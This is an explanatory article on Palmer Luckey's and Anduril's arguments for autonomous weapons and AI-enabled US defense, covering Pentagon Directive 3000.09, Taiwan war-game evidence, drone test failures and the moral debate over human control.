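# Palmer Luckey's case for autonomous weapons and AI-enabled US defense

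## Palmer Luckey, Anduril and what an autonomous weapon is

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and entrepreneur who founded Oculus, which made virtual-reality headsets, and Anduril Industries, which makes weapons, sensors and the software that connects them. He is a prominent advocate of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on and given them a task. Brian Schimpf is Anduril's chief executive, but Luckey is its best-known voice. Since autumn 2026, Luckey has also co-led Project Meridian, a study of future warfare for the US Department of Defense.

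### From virtual reality to weapons

Luckey worked on a military project before he had a company. He said in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026) that as a teenager he lied about his age and got work at an Army-funded research center, on a program that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. At 19 he was living in a camper trailer and earning the minimum wage when the investor Peter Thiel gave him a million dollars to start Oculus. Facebook bought Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014.

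Luckey was out of Facebook by 2017. He told CBS News, in *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, that his exit "boils down to" a $9,000 donation he made in 2016 to a group that supported Donald Trump and opposed Hillary Clinton. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, has denied that Luckey's political views were the reason.

Luckey founded Anduril in 2017, after considering companies that would tackle obesity or fix the prison system. He has said he wanted to show that he was not a one-hit wonder. He also cites what he calls a "national divorce" between Silicon Valley, whose early growth relied on defense money, and the military, which it no longer wanted to work for. A third motive comes from his time at the research center, where he says he first saw how the Pentagon buys things.

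### A company that builds first and sells afterwards

Five large contractors have dominated American defense for decades: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. According to CBS News, one of them typically brings the Pentagon an idea, and if the Pentagon likes it, the government pays for development, even when the work runs late or over budget. Many of these contracts are "cost-plus", meaning the government repays the company's costs and adds a fee. Luckey argues that a company paid this way has no reason to economize, because an engineer who cuts an item's cost from $6 million to $3 million also reduces the amount on which the fee is based. This somewhat overstates the incentive, since procurement rules forbid a fee that rises automatically with actual spending, but a company can still negotiate a larger fee when the estimated cost is higher.

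Anduril instead decides what to build, pays for the development, and then offers the government a finished product. It bears the loss if nobody buys and keeps the savings if the product comes in cheap and early. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that the company makes a margin of about 40 percent on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what competitors do, though these are his own figures. He also said that Anduril puts 100 percent of its revenue into research and development, against 1 to 3 percent at other defense companies. That cannot be literally true, since some revenue has to pay for making the goods. A few sentences later he said, more plausibly, that customers' money goes either into the product or into the next one. He is in no hurry to show a profit, so "our own money" is in good part investors' money.

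He concedes that the model has limits, since no company can build a $14 billion nuclear aircraft carrier on the chance that its only possible customer will want it. He would also keep nuclear weapons under the old system, along with some defenses against biological weapons, because a private laboratory selling protection against a germ would profit if the germ got out.

Even Anduril's best-known success, an uncrewed fighter jet called the Fury, had both company money and a government contract behind it. Luckey says Anduril spent $900 million of its own on the jet and its factory. He also says the Fury first flew 556 days after Anduril signed a government contract, so the Air Force had committed itself before the flight.

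Investors have backed the model. In October 2026 Anduril let current and former employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). Three months earlier, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) had reported discussions at a higher figure, which would rival the valuations of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The October valuation was about 41 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. It was also based on a sale capped at about $1.3 billion, a small share of the company from which to estimate the value of the whole.

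In May 2026 Anduril had about 7,000 employees, more than half of them in California. Its government work includes the Fury program for the Air Force, an Army project to build augmented-reality headsets, and a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, announced on October 6, 2026. Luckey therefore stands to make a great deal of money from the policies he recommends, and he jokes about it. When his Hoover interviewer asked whether a $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget was too much, he replied that he couldn't say so, because he might then get less of it.

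### What Lattice does

Anduril sells dozens of kinds of hardware, but in his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) called a software platform, Lattice, its core system. Lattice combines data from many sensors and directs many weapons and vehicles.

Suppose a hostile drone is approaching a military base. Radar, cameras, satellites and friendly drones each send what they detect to Lattice. The software combines the data, so that a blip on one screen and a shape on another are tracked as a single object with a position and a course. It then works out what the object probably is and what could deal with it, and sends a machine, perhaps an interceptor or a jammer, to carry out the task. CBS News reports that the whole sequence can run faster than a person could complete it.

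*Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Luckey wants every sensor to be able to serve every "effector", the military's word for whatever acts on the target. He wants this to include allied forces' equipment as well. In older arrangements, a missile battery may depend on its own radar, and one service's equipment may be unable to read another's. Shared software also reduces the number of people a force needs, and Luckey talks of one person commanding 100 aircraft. Because code determines so much of a weapon's behavior, Anduril can change what the weapon does after delivery.

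A person can be involved at any point in this chain, whether approving every shot, approving only the mission as a whole, or just watching. The same interceptor running the same software can be an autonomous weapon under one of these arrangements but not under another.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for use in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the United States has one for its own forces. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." To engage a target is to attack it, but the important part of the definition is that the weapon can also select the target.

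An attack on a column of enemy tanks could use a remotely piloted, semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon. With a remotely piloted weapon, a person elsewhere watches the tanks on a screen, steers the aircraft and fires. That person makes every decision that matters, and control depends on the communications link. If the operator instead picks out the column and launches a missile that finds its own way there, the directive calls the weapon semi-autonomous. The missile may track the tanks, and even time its own attack, provided that a person chose them. If the operator sends a weapon to search an area and attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous. The directive says explicitly that an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a type of tank, because someone or something still has to decide which tanks to hit.

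Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in July 2026 that writers routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. Even careful readers classify weapons differently from everyday speech. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, treats remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous.

Two kinds of human control are particularly easy to confuse. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A kill switch lets a person stop a weapon that has already started its task. If the operator is distracted or overwhelmed, or the enemy has jammed the link, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, but a weapon with only a kill switch continues its task.

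Luckey told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. That may be a valuable safeguard, but a weapon with a kill switch can still be autonomous. Under the Department of Defense directive, autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which pick their own targets while a human can step in.

Luckey also objects to remote control partly because an enemy only has to "break the remote part" to defeat a remotely piloted weapon. This is in some tension with the kill switch, since jamming that cuts off a pilot could also cut off a stop command. The directive addresses this by requiring limits that work without a link. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request further instructions.

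### Three Anduril machines, sorted by what they decide

The Roadrunner is a reusable interceptor with two small jet engines. According to CBS News, it can take off, identify a drone and strike it, or land and try again if it finds nothing. It therefore makes the decision that critics of autonomous weapons object to most, the decision to strike, but only against a narrow class of uncrewed targets. Luckey said in 2025 that it had already been used in combat.

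Anduril says its Dive XL, a submarine the size of a school bus, can travel 1,000 miles submerged. Australia has put $58 million into it. It is the most independent of the three. Luckey describes sending it away for months with orders to listen for certain sounds, then flee from one, hide from another and follow a third, all without contacting anyone. None of those orders is to attack, so the submarine could operate alone for months and still not be an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed vehicles. If the submarine were armed and allowed to choose its own targets, it would clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

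The Fury is harder to classify. It has no cockpit and flies alongside crewed fighters, where it follows orders, makes recommendations and takes risks that commanders would not want a human pilot to take. Software flies the aircraft, but whether it counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive depends on its orders. It would be semi-autonomous if told to attack a particular group of enemy aircraft that a pilot had picked out, and autonomous if told to shoot down any fighter of a certain model. Luckey told the Hoover Institution in May 2026 that the Air Force intends to buy many aircraft of this type, from Anduril and from competitors such as General Atomics.

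### What the Pentagon's rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define "appropriate." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Many supporters of an international treaty want a different standard, meaningful human control, under which a person must understand and judge each use of force well enough to be responsible for it. Human Rights Watch called the directive's 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

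The directive does require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship or an occupied base from a sudden or massed attack does not need this approval if it fires only at objects. A Roadrunner guarding a base could well qualify for this exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover mines, which Luckey often uses as his example of a stupid weapon.

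A weapon has to go through the senior review again if its algorithms, targets or mission change enough to take it beyond what the officials approved. This provision is directly relevant to a company that promises constant software updates.

These rules may already have changed or may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the definitions here come from the 2023 text.

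Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Regulation would then cover something closer to Lattice than to any one drone. In the Senate, a defense bill would write parts of the directive into law, including a duty to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it does not specify what human judgment would consist of.

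Luckey's case for autonomous weapons has three parts, and critics dispute each on different grounds. The first is an empirical claim that the United States can deter China from attacking Taiwan only by building these weapons in very large numbers. He also argues that refusing to build them has no moral merit, because the real alternative is weapons that cannot tell one target from another. Finally, he argues that elected governments, rather than engineers and AI companies, should decide how the military uses them.

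## The military argument: deterring China with large numbers of autonomous weapons

Luckey made his military argument most fully in his TED talk of April 8, 2025, which he opened with an imaginary war. China hits Taiwan with ballistic missiles and cyberattacks and sends an invasion fleet. The United States tries to help but has too few weapons, and too few ships and aircraft to carry them, and Taiwan falls within weeks. Near the end of the talk Luckey ran the invasion again, this time with autonomous drones, submarines and fighters on Taiwan's side, and no Chinese soldier got ashore. The argument that connects the two versions has five steps:

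1. Countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or cost too much, so what counts is China's own estimate of its chances.
2. China is outbuilding the United States. It has the largest navy and the largest missile arsenal in the world, and 232 times the American capacity to build ships.
3. The United States would use up its precision munitions in eight days.
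4. It cannot make up the difference with people, and shouldn't try to.
5. That leaves weapons that factories can turn out cheaply and in bulk, and that need few people to operate them. Only AI makes such weapons good enough to restore deterrence.

Anduril had been making a similar case for some time. In December 2024 its strategy chief, Christian Brose, told a House committee that the American defense industry had "failed to keep pace and adapt with the times" (Brose 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*).

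Luckey added two explanations for China's lead when he spoke to the Hoover Institution in May 2026. He said Chinese manufacturers get roughly ten times as much for a dollar, mainly because they have good engineers and automation, and that labor there is no longer especially cheap. He also said China is building its military for one purpose, taking and holding Taiwan, while the United States prepares to fight on two or more fronts anywhere in the world.

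The first explanation is a problem for his conclusion, because if China's great strength is making things cheaply in large numbers, it is well placed to win a contest in cheap, numerous weapons. Luckey answers that Americans are still far ahead at inventing things, and that they should stop publishing their inventions in patents, which he calls "Chinese instruction manuals". He thinks secrecy would be worth the trouble if it gained them even one year. But a year's lead in design may not help much against a rival that can then build several copies for every American one.

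### Where the numbers come from

Luckey named no sources in the talk, but the 232-fold figure matches a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that became public in 2023. The slide put Chinese shipyard capacity at about 23 million tons and American capacity at less than 100,000. The gap is real, but it covers ships of every kind, and Chinese yards build mostly merchant ships. China does have more warships than the United States, though the American fleet is heavier in total. The comparison also leaves out Japan and South Korea, American allies that are the largest shipbuilders after China. Anduril is developing an autonomous warship with South Korea's Hyundai, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, from late November 2025.

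Shipbuilding capacity matters most in a long war, when each side has to replace the ships it loses. In Luckey's scenario, Taiwan falls within weeks, before anyone could finish a new destroyer. The 232-fold gap in capacity is therefore better evidence about a war that lasts for years than about the one he describes.

The closest published match for Luckey's eight-day figure is a 2023 CSIS study by Seth Jones, *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*. It found that in a war over Taiwan the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week. The scarcest was an anti-ship missile that aircraft can fire from beyond the reach of most Chinese defenses. American forces did not run out of everything at once, and they typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles of all kinds in three weeks of simulated fighting. Luckey applied a finding about the most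 useful missiles to the whole precision arsenal. His underlying worry holds up, however, and the shortage may have grown since then. In May 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, he told the Hoover Institution that the United States had "just depleted" its magazines.

### What happened in the CSIS war games

The claim that Taiwan would fall within weeks has much weaker support. Christian Brose, now Anduril's president, wrote in his 2020 book *The Kill Chain* that the United States had lost nearly every war game against China over the previous decade. Most were classified Pentagon games, so outsiders can't check what the players assumed.

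CSIS published its own series of wargames in January 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. They set a Chinese invasion in 2026 and played it 24 times. Teams moved forces on a map in turns that each represented about three and a half days, and the designers used historical data and weapons performance to decide each clash. The designers changed assumptions, such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from its bases, to see which ones mattered.

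In most of the games the invasion failed and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. The American losses usually included two aircraft carriers. China's fleet was devastated. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone.

These results contradict the first of Luckey's two scenarios, provided the United States joins the war promptly. They do not prove that the United States would win a real war, because they depend on judgments, including how well missiles would work and how soon it would act. CSIS and Luckey largely agree on munitions, and one of the study's main recommendations was to buy more long-range anti-ship missiles. But crewed aircraft launched those missiles in the games, and the invasion usually failed without the large numbers of autonomous weapons that Luckey calls for.

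### Why he wants autonomy as well as more missiles

Luckey favors large numbers of autonomous weapons mostly because of the shortage of people. He told CBS News that having one person command 100 aircraft would be much easier than putting a pilot in each, and would risk far fewer American lives. At that ratio, having a human approve each decision is hardly practical in a fast battle. If each aircraft needed one decision a minute, the commander would have 0.6 seconds per decision.

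He applies the same reasoning to the Navy, which he thinks needs a thousand ships or more instead of about 300. Most would still have crews, but much smaller ones. He imagines an aircraft carrier with 120 people aboard instead of 5,000, and a destroyer with 50 instead of a thousand. (A typical American destroyer actually has a crew of about 300.) Some ships, which he calls "Twinkie ships", could wait for war in dry dock, sealed in a wrapper full of argon gas, which would save the cost of sailing them to keep crews in practice. The Twinkie ship is only a concept, and he estimates that autonomy would take about five years to contribute usefully at sea and ten to do "the really interesting things".

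Terrill reported that in October 2026 Luckey called for missiles that car factories can make and aircraft that tractor factories can make. He cites as precedent the Second World War, when Ford built a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes. Ford's plant reached that pace only in 1944, about three years after construction began, so the example also shows that a country has to start years before it needs the weapons.

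The Pentagon has begun to buy weapons this way. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with Anduril to expand production of a lower-cost cruise missile (Singsit, *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*, 2026). In October Anduril unveiled an interceptor for a launcher that now fires the expensive Patriot PAC-3, and the company plans to make several thousand a year (Militarnyi, *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Missile as a Low-Cost Alternative to the PAC-3*, 2026). Brose has argued that cheaper weapons would keep the military from quickly using up its costliest ones (Stassis, *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*, 2026). These missiles do not depend on autonomy in the strict sense, since a person can still pick each one's target.

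Weapons described as cheap also vary widely in price. In early 2025, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the Air Force expected to buy at least 1,000 drone wingmen, the class that includes the Fury, at around $30 million each. That is well below the price of a crewed fighter, but losing 100 would cost $3 billion. It is therefore doubtful that the Fury is attritable, meaning cheap enough that a military can afford to lose many of them.

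### The world gun store

Luckey wants the United States to arm its allies so that Americans don't have to do most of the fighting. He has said that the country should go from being "the world police" to being "the world gun store", and arm its allies until they are "prickly porcupines" that nobody wants to step on. He told the Hoover Institution that Americans no longer have the will for another large ground war on someone else's behalf, even in a just cause. He also thinks the United States has to keep weapons in stock, deliver them on time, and not treat buyers as if they had nowhere else to go, because China and Russia sell weapons too.

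Taiwan is the obvious customer, and its experience shows the policy's main weakness, which is that the American government decides when weapons can be sold. Blanchard (2026) reported in *Defence firm Anduril says US delay on Taiwan arms sales affecting its business* that President Trump held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan for months in 2026 and called it a "very good negotiating chip" with China. Luckey said in Taipei on September 19 that the delay was affecting Anduril and that he had discussed it with Trump.

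On the same visit, Luckey urged Taiwan to make more weapons for export so that foreign orders would sustain the industry it needs for its own defense, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports* (2026). That would make Taiwan less dependent on political shifts in Washington. In his Taipei Times article *Defense revolution is underway* (2026), he had already praised Taiwan's plan to become a drone-making hub by 2030.

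The CSIS war games support the part of this policy that calls for arming Taiwan before a war, because China could cut the island off once fighting began and Taiwan would have to fight with what it already had. But Taiwan lost when no one came to help. CSIS did not test a Taiwan that had spent years stockpiling autonomous weapons, so Luckey could still be right that a Taiwan armed this way would do better. The published evidence suggests that it would also need American forces.

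### How Anduril's weapons have performed

Large numbers of autonomous weapons will deter China only if China believes that they work. In late November 2025, a Reuters report on drone crashes and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described a series of failures at Anduril. The incidents below come from the Reuters report and from The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes both reports. Anduril's replies come from the Reuters report and from Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

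| When and where | What happened | Anduril's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, from 2022 | About 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones struggled against Russian jamming | "Everyone was having problems"; an improved Ghost X followed in December 2023 |
| Germany, January 2025 | A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in a US Army exercise | A rotor problem, since fixed |
| Navy exercise, May 2025 | More than a dozen drone boats running Lattice did not follow instructions and shut down automatically | A software fault, since fixed |
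| Florida, November 2025 | One Altius drone fell 8,000 feet in an Air Force test, and a second spiraled to the ground | "Isolated examples" among hundreds of tests |

Almost two months earlier, Reuters (2025) had reported that an Army memo called a battlefield communications system from Anduril and the software company Palantir "very high risk". Anduril says that early reviews found security flaws in a test version and that engineers corrected them within weeks.

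Anduril says it fails often because it tests constantly, with more than 200 engineers running thousands of tests a year at six sites. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reports that Luckey wrote on X that Anduril would not slow down, because slowing down was what its competitors wanted. It also notes that the first American spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned any film. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Luckey mocked the attention paid to a fire during one test, which he said had burned 0.0002 percent of the site.

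This defense works well for a prototype but less well for the Altius, which Anduril had described as battle-ready and had already delivered to Taiwan. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. Neither side's evidence includes a failure rate. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed, and Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results.

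The record in Ukraine is also hard to assess. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023, and Luckey said in March 2025 that they had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a later delivery worth £30 million, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, so outsiders cannot confirm the damage. Anduril concedes that Altius and Ghost both struggled early in the war, when jamming cut the hit rate of many drones to 10 to 15 percent. At a 10 percent hit rate, each target hit costs ten times the price of one drone, so comparisons based on unit price need care.

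The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that large numbers of cheap drones matter. A Ukrainian minister said the country had sent a million to the front in 2024. But 96 percent were Ukrainian-made, and most of the small attack drones in that war have had a human pilot. As Luckey argues, jamming gives both armies a reason to add autonomy. So far, though, the war has provided better evidence for the value of large numbers than for the value of weapons that choose their own targets.

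Anduril's results in 2026 look better. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) describes the Fury's first flight, in October 2025, as semi-autonomous. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company still had "a lot to do", including proving the aircraft's speed, stealth and weapons. The rival aircraft from General Atomics crashed after takeoff in April 2026, according to Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026). In June both companies won contracts to build the Air Force's first drone wingmen, with six other firms competing to write the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September the Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters but had not yet truly demonstrated crewed and uncrewed jets working as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s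 YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*), so one person commanding 100 of them is still a long way off.

### Arms races and escalation

Critics of a build-up worry that China would respond with its own, leaving both countries better armed but no safer. Luckey replied in the TED talk that if the United States doesn't lead in military AI, authoritarian governments that don't share its ethical norms will. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks American restraint alone would stop the race, but it doesn't show that the race would end in deterrence.

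The first step of his argument also creates a problem of timing. Disagreement about who would win is one cause of war, but the political scientist James Fearon described others in a well-known 1995 article. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 to each side, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and China has a 60 percent chance of winning today. Attacking now is worth 60 minus 10, or 50, to China. If an American build-up will cut China's chance to 20 percent, the most the United States would later concede to avoid a war is 20 plus 10, or 30. Even if both governments agree on all these numbers, China does better by attacking before the build-up is finished. Luckey expects his navy to take ten years, which would be a long time for China to have that incentive. If the United States builds nothing, however, China keeps its 60 percent chance of winning.

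One objection to autonomous weapons is that their speed could escalate a conflict. Luckey's Hoover interviewer read him a warning from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, that nobody can tell exactly what will happen when AI fighters on both sides meet. Luckey disagreed, saying that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots and that engineers can build flight software that responds "the exact same way every single time". He added that he would bet his life that such a system could tell a destroyer from a fishing boat.

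He may be right about the software in one aircraft, but Kissinger was talking about two aircraft interacting. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used simple programs to price the same book about flies. One program charged about 1.27 times the rival's price, and the other charged 0.998 times. Since 1.27 times 0.998 is more than 1, each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent, until a copy cost more than $23 million, even though each program followed its rule consistently. However often the Air Force tests its own code, it can't test it against China's.

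The available evidence comes from war games. In one that the research organization RAND published in 2020, both sides had autonomous weapons, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that this danger is plausible, but not how likely it is. For a 2024 study, CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a game of a war over Taiwan 15 times with nuclear weapons included, and found that the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was about to fail. Autonomous weapons would create that situation if they stopped the invasion at sea, as Luckey hopes they could. He would say that China would foresee the defeat and never invade. But if deterrence failed, the risk of nuclear war could be highest when the defense was succeeding.

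### Demonstrations as evidence

Some critics object to how Luckey argues as much as to what he concludes. *Demonstrating the Future of War*, an essay by Vanderborght and Nadibaidze on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that companies such as Anduril and Palantir use polished videos and imagined battles to present themselves as authorities on future war. Luckey's TED talk is their opening example. They argue that such presentations make AI weapons look necessary and leave out civilians, wreckage and confusion. They quote the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who calls this kind of vision "a fantasy of omniscience and omnipotence". They worry that it persuades governments to put speed and experimentation ahead of safety and usefulness.

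Luckey gave a partial answer when he told his Hoover audience, "Don't trust me," since he makes billions of dollars from selling weapons. He advised them to ask the people who would have to use the weapons, such as the Air Force unit flying the Fury. That is good advice, but most people would find it hard to follow because militaries keep much of what they learn about their weapons secret. Semafor has reported that Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg, who has full access to that information, wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys". The Pentagon has since given Anduril much larger orders.

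The critics are right about the TED talk itself. In Luckey's second scenario nobody jams the drones, none of them crashes, and China has no autonomous weapons of its own. CSIS also war-gamed a hypothetical conflict, but it published its assumptions and then ran the game again with less favorable ones.

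## The moral argument: smart weapons, dumb weapons and the case for a ban

Luckey also defends autonomous weapons on moral grounds that don't depend on Taiwan. He argues that armies will keep using weapons whatever anyone decides about AI, so the choice is between weapons that can recognize what they are about to hit and weapons that can't. His standard example is the land mine. In May 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that there is "no moral high ground to making a land mine" that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor.

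Luckey has used this example in at least three forms, and some press reports mix them up. At Pepperdine University in October 2024, he posed it as a question about a school bus and a Russian tank, according to Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*. In the question-and-answer session after his TED talk in April 2025, he criticized people who refuse to use AI and so leave mines unable to tell the difference. On *60 Minutes* a month later, he criticized people who make the crude mines.

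A person can also refuse to make either kind of mine, as many of Luckey's opponents do. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign behind the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work, later helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But the treaty does not cover Luckey's example, because a mine set off by a bus or a tank is an anti-vehicle mine, which is still legal. He is right that armies use such mines and that a better sensor would spare some buses.

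His other example at Pepperdine was about bombs. Business Insider's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024) quotes him asking what "moral victory" there is in having to use "larger bombs with more collateral damage" because rules forbid weapons that can get past jamming and strike precisely. He is right that less accurate bombs need to be larger, because the explosive needed to wreck a target by blast rises with roughly the cube of the miss distance. If jamming doubles that distance, the bomb needs about eight times the explosive, and the blast covers four times the ground. However, a bomb that guides itself to a building a person chose is only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, and the main treaty proposals would not restrict it.

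### When smarter weapons do more harm

A weapon with a lower error rate can still kill more civilians if an army uses many more of them. Suppose an army fires 100 crude weapons and 20 percent hit civilians, which is 20 wrongful strikes. If it instead fires 2,000 smarter weapons and only 2 percent hit civilians, there are 40 wrongful strikes.

Luckey could fairly answer that the smarter weapons also hit 1,960 proper targets, against 80 for the crude ones. An army would have to fire 2,450 crude weapons to hit that many, and would hit civilians 490 times. So a lot depends on whether smart weapons replace crude ones in a war that would happen anyway, or lead armies to strike targets they would otherwise leave alone. Luckey wants these weapons to be cheap and numerous and to need few people to operate them, which makes the second outcome hard to dismiss.

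Both calculations depend on knowing the error rates. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of technology at The New School and is a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has objected that outsiders don't know Anduril's. Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act* quotes him asking CNN Business, "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" He said nobody really knows without testing the system.

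Luckey came closest to a reply in his Hoover Institution interview. He said software can compare a ship's heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake, and that nothing else matches a destroyer on all of them. That is probably true, but a destroyer is an easy case. China already uses fishing boats as a maritime militia, and in an invasion of Taiwan it would probably carry some of its troops on civilian ferries. Software could recognize a ferry perfectly and still be unable to detect whether it was carrying soldiers or families.

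A low error rate can also be misleading when real targets are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vessels in a strait are warships. Software that mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vessels for warships would wrongly flag about 10 of them, as many as there are real warships.

Luckey also told his Hoover audience that engineers can formally verify this kind of software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. That works well for flight controls, but nobody has a mathematical specification of what a school bus looks like. Software that responds the same way every time will also repeat the same mistake in every weapon that carries it.

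Pentagon testers can measure what outsiders can't, and Luckey tells doubters to ask the military. That check weakened in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. There is good reason to want such an office. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people working closely with Ukraine's military said, off the record, that many new weapons from a range of companies had not performed as advertised.

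### Why not remote control?

The choice between smart and dumb weapons leaves out remotely piloted ones, whose operators can see that a target is a school bus. Luckey told the TED audience that people who suggest using these are usually "non-technical". He said that a large war doesn't allow "a one-to-one ratio of people to systems", and that there is no moral high ground in a defense that fails once the enemy learns to jam it.

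The war in Ukraine, where jamming has defeated many drones, partly supports Luckey's argument. But both armies have also flown drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block. These drones have a range of tens of kilometers at most, so they would be little help across the Pacific. With other drones, the pilot picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is worst. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let software fly a weapon, but a weaker reason to let it choose what to attack.

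His point about numbers is stronger, since one person commanding 100 aircraft could hardly approve every attack.

### What Luckey has said about human control

In Sydney in August 2022, Luckey promised that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop", according to Scott-Stevenson, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. He said the software makes no life-or-death decisions "without a person who's directly responsible for that happening". Earlier that evening, he had said that "billions of robots" acting together could not each have a human pilot. Scott-Stevenson thought these statements were inconsistent. A person can approve an attack without flying the weapon, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other, but nobody could approve the attacks of billions of robots one at a time.

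At Pepperdine two years later, he used the land mine to answer critics who say that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. That argument rejects a rule with no exceptions, which is narrower than supporting full autonomy, and press accounts of the talk don't report which decisions he would hand over. At TED he said "I love killer robots", but also that people should judge each use "problem by problem" and ask whether someone is taking responsibility for it. In May 2025 he pointed to Anduril's kill switches, which CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* describes as a way for humans to step in during an emergency or when a weapon does something it shouldn't.

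Taken literally, the 2022 promise conflicts with the later statements, because a kill switch doesn't require anyone to approve an attack. The two are consistent if Luckey meant all along that some person must answer for each attack, whether or not that person approved it. This is probably his real view, since his exact words in Sydney allow it and it matches what he said at TED. But it is a much weaker promise than "human in the loop" suggests. A kill switch would be of little use on an armed Dive XL submarine that was out of contact for months.

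Another reason not to rely too heavily on Luckey's phrasing is that, according to Gizmodo, he called himself "a propagandist" and said he would "twist the truth". He was answering a question at Pepperdine about whether he still thought like a journalist, which he had once studied to be.

### Pandora's box

Journalists sometimes tell Luckey that the world shouldn't open Pandora's box. He replied at TED that it has been open for decades. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radars that guide air defenses. The Aegis combat system on American destroyers can lock on to targets and fire by itself, and most warships carry close-in guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. He traces autonomous weapons back to pit traps, whose makers also decided on violence long before it happened. His history is sound except for one slightly wrong date. He places anti-radiation missiles before the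 Vietnam War, but the first widely used American one, the Shrike, arrived during it.

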